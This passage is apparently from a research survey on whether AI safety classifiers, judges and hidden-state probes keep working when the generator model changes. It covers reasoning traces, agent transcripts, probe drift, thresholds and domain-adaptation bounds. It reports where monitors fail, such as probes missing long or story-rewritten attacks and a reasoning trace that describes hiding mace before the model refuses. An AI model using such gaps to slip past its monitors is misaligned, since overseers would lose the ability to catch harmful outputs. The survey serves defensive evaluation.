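A value of T above 1 reduces overconfidence by pulling every score towards 0.5. But it never moves a score across 0.5 or changes which of two texts scores higher, so at a threshold of 0.5 the guard model still misses the same harmful texts. Fitting T also requires labelled examples, and a value that suits the old generator's text may not suit the new one's. Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which they recommend particularly when there are no labelled examples for tuning. This method gives the model an input without content to estimate its built-in preference for one answer, then corrects for that preference. The correction can change verdicts, but an input without content carries no information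 about a new generator's style.

### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This is a new kind of text for guard models trained on prompts and final answers. A trace can also be harmful when the answer isn't. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its trace, then refuses in its final answer.

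Wu and colleagues collected 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and final answer from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. For 14 of the 18 guard models tested, F1 was highest on prompts, lower on final answers and lowest on traces. Six of the 18 are shown here.

| Guard model | Prompts | Final answers | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
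| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 50.7 |

The comparison between answers and traces is fair in one respect, because nearly the same share of each was harmful (45% and 46%). Flagging every trace as harmful would give an F1 of about 63. WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 scored below that on traces, and Llama Guard 3 only matched it. YuFeng-XGuard scored just two points lower on traces than on answers, so a guard model of this size can classify traces almost as well as answers.

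Wu and colleagues' labels are less reliable than the human ones in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took the majority vote of three language models and asked people only when none of the models in the majority could quote a passage to support its label. The three models can make the same mistake, and a guard model that also makes it would be scored as correct. It is also a policy choice whether a harmful idea should count as harm when a model considers it and then rejects it, and a guard model trained on final answers may have learned a different rule.

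Guard models' high scores on prompts can also depend on the prompts being familiar. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly labelled 91.0% of prompts from public sets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Nearly all of the new prompts were harmful, and many were phrased to look like ordinary business or research requests.

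The largest drop on reasoning traces comes from a 2026 competition described in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026). Entrants received a request, a reasoning trace and a final answer, and had to decide whether the trace was safe. Some requests were openly harmful, some hid the harm, and some were harmless but contained alarming words. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the training traces. Its macro-F1 was 0.834 on held-out validation data but 0.448 on the test, roughly what coin flips would achieve. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500.

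The length and language of the traces changed along with the writing style. The training traces were in one language and ran to between 8,000 and 12,000 characters, while the test traces averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. The result shows that a validation score can reveal little about performance on very different data, but it doesn't estimate what happens when a company updates its generator. Condrey also argues that the best model in validation became the worst on the test, but his own figures contradict this. That model, XLM-RoBERTa, came second on the test among the four approaches with a validation score.

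Condrey did better with a simpler rule, which called a trace unsafe only if a language model judged the request harmful and the trace contained no phrase from a list of refusals in 22 languages. This scored 0.640, and adding more language-model votes raised the score to 0.660. The winning team reached 0.75. Looking for refusals carries over between writers better than learning what unsafe traces look like, but the rule passes any trace that sets out something harmful before refusing, as in the airport example.

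### Agent transcripts

Judges also read transcripts of AI agents, which record an agent's actions as well as its writing. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the transcripts fixed and reworded the policy. The experiment measures how much verdicts can change when the agent's behaviour and the meaning of the rules stay the same. It doesn't measure the effect of having a new agent write the transcript.

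The four main judges that Weng and colleagues tested were small commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers first ran identical inputs several times to measure how often verdicts changed without any edits. They then rephrased the policy, or moved its exceptions to the front, and had three annotators confirm that the meaning was the same. These edits reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical inputs. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

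The 9.1% is probably higher than a typical user would see, because ambiguous cases make up half of Weng and colleagues' main sample but only about a tenth of the dataset it came from. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often when inputs were reworded than when they were repeated unchanged.

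## What happens to a classifier that reads a model's internal representations when the model is updated?

When a developer updates a generator, a probe on its hidden states receives different numbers for the same text. Tests on real updates found that the old probe usually still gives harmful texts higher scores than harmless ones, but its threshold may no longer be in the right place. This is a milder effect than in one simulation, which suggested that even a tiny change would make such a probe useless.

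### What the probe computes

If h(x) is the hidden state for a text x, a linear probe computes the score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold T. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. When an update replaces h(x) with h′(x), the score changes by w · (h′(x) − h(x)). If that change is about the same for every text, all the scores move together. AUROC stays the same, since it depends only on the order of the scores, but more or fewer texts reach T. If the change varies from text to text, the order can suffer too. Movement perpendicular to w has no effect.

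Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The generator already computes its hidden states, so the probe only adds a weighted sum. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they read. A probe on a separate guard model loses most of this computational advantage, though developers can also use the guard model's hidden states to monitor drift.

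### A collapse in simulation

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on hidden states from two Qwen models. The models processed 10,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half of them toxic, and the researchers scaled each hidden state to length 1. To simulate model updates, they altered the test vectors and left the classifiers unchanged.

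AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance, once the drift parameter σ reached 0.028. Mean confidence (the probability the classifier assigns to its own prediction) fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team monitoring it might notice little change. Of the wrong predictions, 72% had a confidence above 0.8.

Sahoo and colleagues equate σ = 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, but this is wrong for their main kind of drift, which adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of 896 coordinates. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60 and is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, whose length is 1, so the vector turns by about arctan 0.60, or 31°. A 1° turn would need a σ of only about 0.0006.

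By the paper's own estimate, even 31° of noise doesn't explain performance falling to chance. The estimate puts a typical score at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary and gives the noise in the score a standard deviation of 0.60, which would reverse a typical decision about 5% of the time. But the estimate relies on assumed weights. The real noise could be larger because the classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which magnifies noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

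The results at lower noise give a check that doesn't depend on those weights. Below σ = 0.01, AUROC fell by less than 5%. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the noise in the score grows in proportion to σ, then AUROC at σ = 0.028 should be about 0.7 or higher, not 0.50.

The result for another simulated drift, which adds one fixed vector of length σ to every text's vector, is even harder to explain. The 1° figure is about right for this drift. Adding the same vector should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged, yet Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse for every kind of drift they tried. An error in how the code processed the altered vectors is one possible cause, but the published figures can't confirm it.

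Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. A replication would need to run the same labelled texts through pairs of real model versions. It should report how far the hidden states moved, both as an angle and relative to each coordinate's normal spread. It should also report AUROC, and the miss rate and false-positive rate at the old threshold. Refitting the probe to the new model would show whether the information had disappeared or only moved. Adding one fixed vector to every text's hidden state would be a useful test of the code.

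The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic text about 20% harder to separate. But its untuned model had 0.6 billion parameters and its tuned one 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. Comparisons at equal size suggest the opposite. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that training OLMo-3 further after the base stage lowered the error of truth probes, regardless of how many labels the probes were trained on.

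### Ranking often survives a real update

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. The probes were then applied unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning that a stronger model had written. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests also contain alarming words, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

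A preliminary run by Tsatsos comes close to directly testing the 1° claim. It included versions of the models trained further by reinforcement learning, whose hidden states had turned by only about 1°, and AUROC changed by at most 0.002. In the same run, the distilled models' hidden states had turned by 16° to 38° on average, about as much as in the simulation. Yet in the main experiment, the probes' performance barely dropped on the distilled models. Much of the movement in real updates is shared between texts or perpendicular to the probe's weights, rather than independent noise added to each text.

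Fine-tuning can still damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested old probes on updated versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, across 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Privacy probes degraded most often. Averaged over all the updates, 57% of them lost at least that much, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes and 8% of probes that separate requests a model should refuse from ones that only sound dangerous. In a smaller check, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still in the model's representations.

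Part of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos may come from where the probes read. Duan used the last token of the formatted prompt at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and picked the layer that worked best on the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred with little loss when they read positions inside the text, but only partially when they read the last position, after the text. Duan also found a larger loss for probes on responses (0.082) than on prompts (0.030), though from only 12 cases. This matters for screening outputs because nearly all of this research uses prompts.

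The kind of training doesn't determine whether an old probe still works either. Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning models had barely changed, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a clear loss during reinforcement learning on code. Its probe was for information held in the context, not for harm. The old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained after refitting.

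### The threshold is less reliable

A deployed probe needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and changed nothing else. They tested 16 public updates this way, two of them on two datasets. These are eight of the 18 results.

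| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Miss rate, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 60% → 21% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 59% → 32% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, both base | 3.2 | 58% → 43% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 26% → 64% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, both chat | 2.3 | 23% → 16% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
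| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5, both chat | 1.0 | 26% → 30% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuning stage | 5.9 | 29% → 10% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second fine-tuning stage | 1.1 | 17% → 16% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The first three rows use a different set of prompts from the rest, so their higher miss rates aren't due to the models alone. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. In the fourth row, the probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts but missed more than twice as many harmful ones. AUROC barely changed in either row.

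A modest shift in scores can substantially change the false-positive rate. If the scores of harmless examples follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9%, and lowering every score by the same amount reduces it to about 0.04%. The spread of the scores can also change. Using the new average and spread, Shire and Kim could account for the change in false positives to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% using the average alone.

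The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 results, but eight of those came from the group in which almost every update turned a base model into a chat model. A company that already runs a chat model is more likely to replace it with a newer one. Shire and Kim tested four such releases. The rate changed by at least a factor of two in two of them, one of which also changed the standard text placed before the user's prompt. Later fine-tuning stages made little difference. This fits *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), in which the directions read by probes for a different property were almost identical across OLMo's later stages but 34° to 44° away from the base model's.

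Safety training seems to move the threshold more than general training does. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, general instruction data raised the false-positive rate to at most 1.6 times its target at any layer, while one set of safety data raised it to 21 times the target. Rechecking the probe may therefore be particularly important after an update meant to make the generator safer.

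### What a repair restores

The simplest repair, which needs no new labels, is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the nine results from the mainly base-to-chat group, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The miss rate can remain high, and ranged from 28% to 65% in these results. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, it was 60% before the update and 65% at the new threshold. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic, and an old collection of model outputs may not resemble what a new generator writes.

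Duan's preferred repair keeps the old probe and fits a linear map from the new model's hidden states to the old model's, using the same unlabelled texts run through both models. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's test, but a case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Such a map can restore the probe's ranking and still leave the old threshold wrong. When Shire and Kim tried such maps with the old threshold, one version left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

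Another approach is to design the probe for updates from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that describe each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts. After updates to Qwen2.5 7B, including refusal training, these probes lost between 0.1 and 1.2 points on average, while standard probes got clearly worse after the refusal training.

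### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini to detect misuse. The researchers tested how well probes for cyberattack requests work on new kinds of input. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Averaging explains much of the difference, since a few harmful sentences hardly change the mean score over a large codebase.

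The researchers' chosen design instead scores short windows of text and takes the highest score. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it had been trained only on shorter prompts. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. These tests changed the input and kept the model fixed, so they don't show how well a probe would work on a new version of Gemini.

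Anthropic's production system screens every exchange with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to the computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Their earlier experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production probe reads the hidden states of Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects.

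The two-stage design makes a rise in the probe's scores less harmful, because extra alarms use computing time before they affect users. A fall in the scores is more dangerous, because the separate classifier doesn't check harmful exchanges that the probe fails to escalate. If an update lowered every score by one standard deviation and the scores followed a bell curve, escalations would drop from 5.5% to about 0.5% of traffic.

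## What does the basic domain adaptation bound guarantee?

The experiments so far tested classifiers on text from particular generators, and results may differ for the next release. Domain adaptation theory gives a bound that holds for any target distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that a classifier's error on the target (here, the new outputs) is at most its error on the source (the training data), plus a distance between the two distributions, plus the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both. This bound can usefully limit average error, but when harm is rare, it usually puts no limit on the miss rate.

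### The three terms

Let ε_S(h) be the source error of a classifier h, meaning the probability that h mislabels a text drawn from the source. Let ε_T(h) be its target error. The bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

H is the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers that the training method can choose from. For a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, H contains one classifier for every choice of weights and offset.

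The HΔH-divergence measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from source to target:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

The maximum runs over all pairs h and h′ in H. If some pair disagrees on 3% of source texts and 7% of target texts, the divergence is at least 0.08. The divergence can't exceed 2, and the bound uses half of it, so that term lies between 0 and 1. The divergence doesn't depend on the correct labels.

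The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in H achieves:

λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

The symbol h* denotes the classifier that achieves this minimum. A small λ means at least one classifier in H has low error on both kinds of text, even if training on the source would never find it.

### The proof

The proof compares h with h* in three steps. If h mislabels a target text, then either h* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree on it. So

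ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*].

The target disagreement can exceed the source disagreement by at most half the divergence, because the divergence covers every pair in H:

Pr_T[h ≠ h*] ≤ Pr_S[h ≠ h*] + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).

When h and h* disagree on a source text, one of them must be wrong:

Pr_S[h ≠ h*] ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*),

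and the last two terms add up to λ. The first and third steps are both cases of the triangle inequality for classification error. The proof doesn't assume covariate shift. Under concept shift, λ absorbs the change in labels.

An earlier version of the bound shows why the distance has to compare disagreements between classifiers. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) used the largest change in how often any single classifier in H flags a text. That is too weak for some hypothesis classes. Suppose H consists of two classifiers that flag the same half of the source texts but opposite halves of the target texts. Each still flags half, so the 2006 distance is zero. If one of the two is always right, the other is right on every source text and wrong on every target text, yet the 2006 formula would put its target error at zero. The HΔH-divergence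 detects the problem because the disagreement between the two classifiers rises from 0% on the source to 100% on the target.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are four kinds of text, and that a new generator makes half of the harmful texts polite.

| Kind of text | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, harmful | 9% | 5% |
| Polite, harmful | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless, on a sensitive topic | 2% | 2% |
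| Other harmless text | 88% | 88% |

The training method can choose from three classifiers.

| Classifier | What it flags | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Blunt harmful texts | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Broad | Everything except other harmless text | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Keyword | Blunt harmful texts and sensitive topics | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Training on the source selects the narrow classifier, which has the lowest source error. The broad classifier has the lowest sum of source and target errors, so it is h* and λ is 4%. The two classifiers disagree on polite harmful texts and sensitive topics, which together make up 3% of the source and 7% of the target. This gap of four percentage points is the largest for any pair of classifiers, so half the divergence is 4%.

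The bound on the narrow classifier's target error is therefore 1% + 4% + 4% = 9%, while its true target error is 5%. The bound is only slightly informative, since a program that flags nothing would have an error of 10%. The four extra points come from the harmless texts on sensitive topics. The narrow classifier gets these texts right, but they add to the bound twice, as errors of the broad classifier and as disagreements between the two classifiers.

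### What can a deployer estimate?

A labelled test set from the source gives a good estimate of ε_S(h). The divergence depends only on the classifiers' verdicts, so unlabelled texts from both distributions are enough to estimate it in principle. Ben-David and colleagues give a version for samples. With m unlabelled texts from each side, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H:

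ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

Here d̂ is the divergence measured on the samples, and v is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexible H is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of texts that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The square root term allows for the chance that the samples misrepresent the distributions.

This allowance can be too large for the bound to be useful. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has a VC dimension of 4,097. With a million unlabelled texts from each side and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.38, although no error rate can exceed 1. Half that is enough for the proof, because the bound also halves the divergence, but 0.69 would still be too large. The allowance would probably be larger for a guard model with billions of parameters. Ben-David and colleagues consider their own experiments much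 too small for the formula to produce meaningful numbers.

The measured divergence d̂ is also hard to compute. The usual approximation is to train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If it mislabels a fraction e of a balanced sample, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 for random guessing and 2 for perfect separation. This estimate can be too low for two reasons. Finding the best separator is computationally intractable for linear classifiers, and a better one than the one trained might give a larger distance. The separator is also chosen from H, while the theorem's divergence is defined over the larger set of disagreements between members of H. A low estimate therefore suggests that the distributions are similar but doesn't give a valid upper limit on the error.

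Such estimates can still help explain results. In a 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They tried three ways of representing the words.

| Representation | Estimated distance (maximum 2) | Training loss on financial news | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
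| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Features matched across the two fields | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The random projection removed most of the distance, but it discarded information the program needed, and the error more than doubled. The matched features reduced the distance just as much while keeping more of that information. With the original features, the two fields were almost perfectly separable, but the program still got about three quarters of the words right. So a large distance makes the guarantee worthless, but it doesn't show that the classifier has failed.

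### Why λ needs target labels

Unlabelled text is not enough to estimate λ. In the example, suppose that half of the target's "other harmless" texts are harmful, but nobody has noticed. The shares in the table and the classifiers' verdicts stay the same, so the divergence is still 0.08. But all three classifiers now miss another 44% of the target texts, and λ rises from 4% to 48%.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. A deployer with those labels could also measure the existing classifier's target error directly, which would be simpler and more precise than using the bound.

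In the experiments on Amazon reviews, λ was treated as negligible because a classifier that learned every word of praise and complaint should work for any product. A similar argument is plausible for harm if the policy is fixed and H is a large guard model. But λ also includes inconsistent labelling. If even the best classifier contradicts the recorded labels on 3% of texts in each distribution, λ is 6% before counting any effect of the new generator.

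A richer hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem. Adding classifiers to H can't increase λ, and may reduce it if one of them does well on both distributions. But it also adds pairs to compare, which can only increase the divergence. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping clouds of points that nonlinear classifiers can tell apart but linear ones can't. A very small H can also make the bound uninformative. If H contains only "flag everything" and "flag nothing", the two disagree on every text in both distributions, so the divergence is zero. If the harm rate is 1% on both sides, λ is 2%, and the bound correctly guarantees that "flag nothing" has a target error of at most 3%, even though it catches no harmful text.

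Some training methods try to shrink the divergence by making source and target texts look alike inside the model. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show how this can backfire in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In their example, the source consists of numbers between −1 and 0 and the target of numbers between 1 and 2. One simple rule labels both perfectly, so λ is 0. Shifting each set onto the range from 0 to 1 makes the two distributions identical, but the correct labels are reversed between them. The divergence is now zero, but λ has risen to 1, and any classifier with no source error is wrong on the whole target.

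### Variants of the bound

Later bounds mostly differ in how they measure the distance between distributions or in what replaces λ. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced the discrepancy distance, the most that the average loss between two members of H can change from one distribution to the other. The loss can be any measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the squared difference between two scores. For binary verdicts, the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence.

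They also replaced the joint classifier h* with two classifiers: h_S, which has the lowest source error in H, and h_T, which has the lowest target error. Their bound for verdicts is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + Pr_S[h ≠ h_S] + disc(S, T) + Pr_S[h_S ≠ h_T].

The newer bound can be up to three times tighter. If H contains one classifier, with an error of 5% on both distributions, the original bound adds that error three times and gives 15%, while the newer one gives 5%. In the worked example, the newer bound is no tighter. Both give 9% for the narrow classifier, and for the broad one the original gives 10% and the newer bound 12%. The newer bound also requires target labels, because nobody can identify h_T without them.

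PAC-Bayes theory studies a weighted collection of classifiers instead of a single one. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a system that draws a classifier at random, according to the weights, each time it labels a text. The distance is the change in the average disagreement between two random draws, which never exceeds the change for the worst pair. In place of λ, the bound uses the change in the probability that two random draws are both wrong.

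With equal weights on the narrow and broad classifiers, the average source error is 1.5%. The probability that two randomly drawn classifiers disagree rises from 1.5% to 3.5%, and half of that increase adds 1% to the bound. The probability that both are wrong rises from 0.75% to 1.75%, which adds another 1%. The bound is therefore 3.5%, which equals the average target error. The two match only because both probabilities rose, and calculating the second 1% requires target labels. A company that used the collection's majority vote would have to double the bound, since a majority vote can be wrong up to twice as often as a randomly drawn classifier.

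Germain and colleagues also give a multiplicative bound. One form multiplies the source probability that two draws are both wrong by the largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any text is more likely under the target than under the source. It then adds half the target disagreement and an allowance for target texts that never occur in the source. In the example, polite harmful texts are five times more likely under the target, so the limit is 5 × 0.75% + 1.75% = 5.5%. Under covariate shift, unlabelled texts may be enough to estimate the density ratio.

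Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the distance between the source and target labelling functions, which is the probability that a text's correct label differs between the two domains. They measure this distance on source texts and on target texts and use the smaller value. The bound then has a separate term for concept shift, which is zero under covariate shift.

As stated, however, their theorem is too strong because it omits a condition. The argument works if H contains the correct labelling functions. If the narrow classifier were instead the only member of H, the divergence would be zero and the correct labels wouldn't have changed, so the formula would limit the classifier's target error to 1%, when it is really 5%. In that case λ is 6%, so the original bound gives a valid limit of 7%.

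Zhao and colleagues' version of the bound is easier to interpret than the basic one, but it isn't tighter. When H contains both labelling functions, λ is never larger than the term that replaces it, because each function has no error on its own domain. Zhao and colleagues give an example where they put λ at 1 and their own term at ½, but the hypothesis class in that example includes a classifier that is always right on the source and right on half of the target, so λ is also ½.

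The need for target labels is a recurring obstacle. Redko and colleagues compared 24 sets of learning bounds and marked 16 as containing a term that can't be estimated.

### From average error to missed harm

All these bounds limit average error, which mixes missed harm with false alarms. If π is the target's harm rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

ε_T(h) = πm + (1 − π)f.

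In the worst case every error is a missed harmful text. A guarantee that ε_T(h) ≤ B therefore implies only that

m ≤ B / π.

The corresponding limit on the false-positive rate is B / (1 − π), which is close to B when harm is rare.

| Harm rate | Miss rate allowed by a 2% error guarantee | False-positive rate allowed by it | Error guarantee needed to keep the miss rate to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% | 1% |
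| 1% | 100% | 2.02% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.002% | 0.01% |

If 0.1% of texts are harmful, a classifier with a 2% error limit could miss all of them, and those misses would make up only a twentieth of the allowed error. The same guarantee still meaningfully limits false alarms.

Better estimates of the divergence wouldn't fix this. The earlier hypothetical classifier, with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, has an average error of about 1% here, ten times the harm rate. Even if source and target were identical and λ were zero, the bound wouldn't rule out the classifier missing every harmful text.

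The share of target texts that the classifier flags, which needs no labels, can tighten the limit a little. If that share is r, then

m ≤ ½ + (B − r) / (2π).

In the worked example, the narrow classifier flags 5% of the target, the harm rate is 10% and the error guarantee B is 9%. Accounting for the flag rate lowers the limit on the miss rate from 90% to 70%, while the true value is 50%. However, the deployer would have to know the target's harm rate, and the formula rarely helps when harm is rare. With a harm rate of 0.1%, a flag rate of 1% and an error guarantee of 2%, the classifier could miss every harmful text and still satisfy the formula.

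A guarantee about missed harm needs a bound for harmful texts alone. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to the harmful part of the source, S₊, and the harmful part of the target, T₊. On harmful texts the only possible error is a miss, so the theorem becomes

m_T(h) ≤ m_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S₊, T₊) + λ₊,

where m_S and m_T are the miss rates on source and target, and λ₊ is the smallest sum of the two that any classifier in H achieves.

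The joint error λ₊ is now zero whenever H includes a classifier that flags everything, since such a classifier misses nothing. Setting the threshold to zero produces one. Only the divergence can then raise the bound above the source miss rate. In the example, polite texts make up 10% of the harmful source texts and 50% of the harmful target texts. The narrow classifier misses all of them and the broad one misses none, so half the divergence is 50% − 10% = 40%. The bound is 10% + 40% + 0% = 50%, which equals the narrow classifier's miss rate on the target.

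To estimate this divergence, a deployer has to know which of the new generator's texts are harmful. A deployer with a representative sample of the harmful ones can directly count how many the classifier misses. Without such a sample, the deployer must assume something about how harmful texts have changed. The simplest such assumption is label shift.

The divergence between all source texts and all target texts is no substitute, because rare harmful texts barely affect it. Suppose 0.1% of both source and target texts are harmful, and the harmless texts don't change. Even if every harmful text took a new form that the classifier misses, half the overall divergence would be at most 0.1%.

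## Does the bound say anything useful about human text and model text?

The basic bound isn't useful for human text and model text, because simple detectors can tell the two apart so reliably that the divergence term alone exceeds one half, the error rate of a coin flip. A more recent bound, which covers one classifier instead of a whole class of them, has given useful limits in tests, but nearly all of those tests used images.

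### Measuring the distance

The proxy A-distance is the estimate 2(1 − 2e) from the previous section, where e is the error of the detector that separates source from target. Suppose the detector labels a fraction a of the target texts and a fraction b of the source texts as "target". Its error is e = ½[(1 − a) + b], so a − b = 1 − 2e. The bound uses half the proxy A-distance, which is therefore a − b.

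*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,261 human passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia text with 1.86 million continuations by six open models. The detectors used only two numbers per text, one for how predictable its tokens were to a reference language model and one for how varied its word sequences were. The paper reports AUROC, which limits e but doesn't determine it. If the scores of human and model texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means e is about 0.12.

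A weaker result holds without any assumption about the scores. If the gap a − b is at most g at every threshold, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − g)²/2. So an AUROC of A requires a gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)) at some threshold.

| What the detector had to recognise | AUROC | e, assuming bell curves | Half the distance | Minimum for scores of any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open model, after training on the other five | 0.929 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
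| An open model, after training on its own text | 0.950 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo or Claude 3 Haiku | above 0.98 | below 7.3% | above 0.85 | above 0.80 |

For a classifier with a source error of 2%, the second row gives a bound of 78% before adding λ. A better detector could only raise this bound. Comments and chatbot answers also differ in topic and format, which should make them easier to separate than these matched passages.

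The models in this experiment all date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may differ for a 2026 generator. The results also depend on how the software picks each token. With one setting of a method called contrastive search, AUROC was only 0.53. But human raters gave text from this method an average of 2.30 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.26 for human text, so a small distance on two features doesn't mean the text reads as if a person wrote it.

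### Why a useless bound isn't a failed classifier

The divergence counts only differences that classifiers in H can express. If H contains both the detector and a classifier that flags nothing, they disagree exactly where the detector outputs "target", so half the divergence is at least 1 − 2e. A guard model's H probably meets this condition, because a developer could fine-tune the same network to detect machine text.

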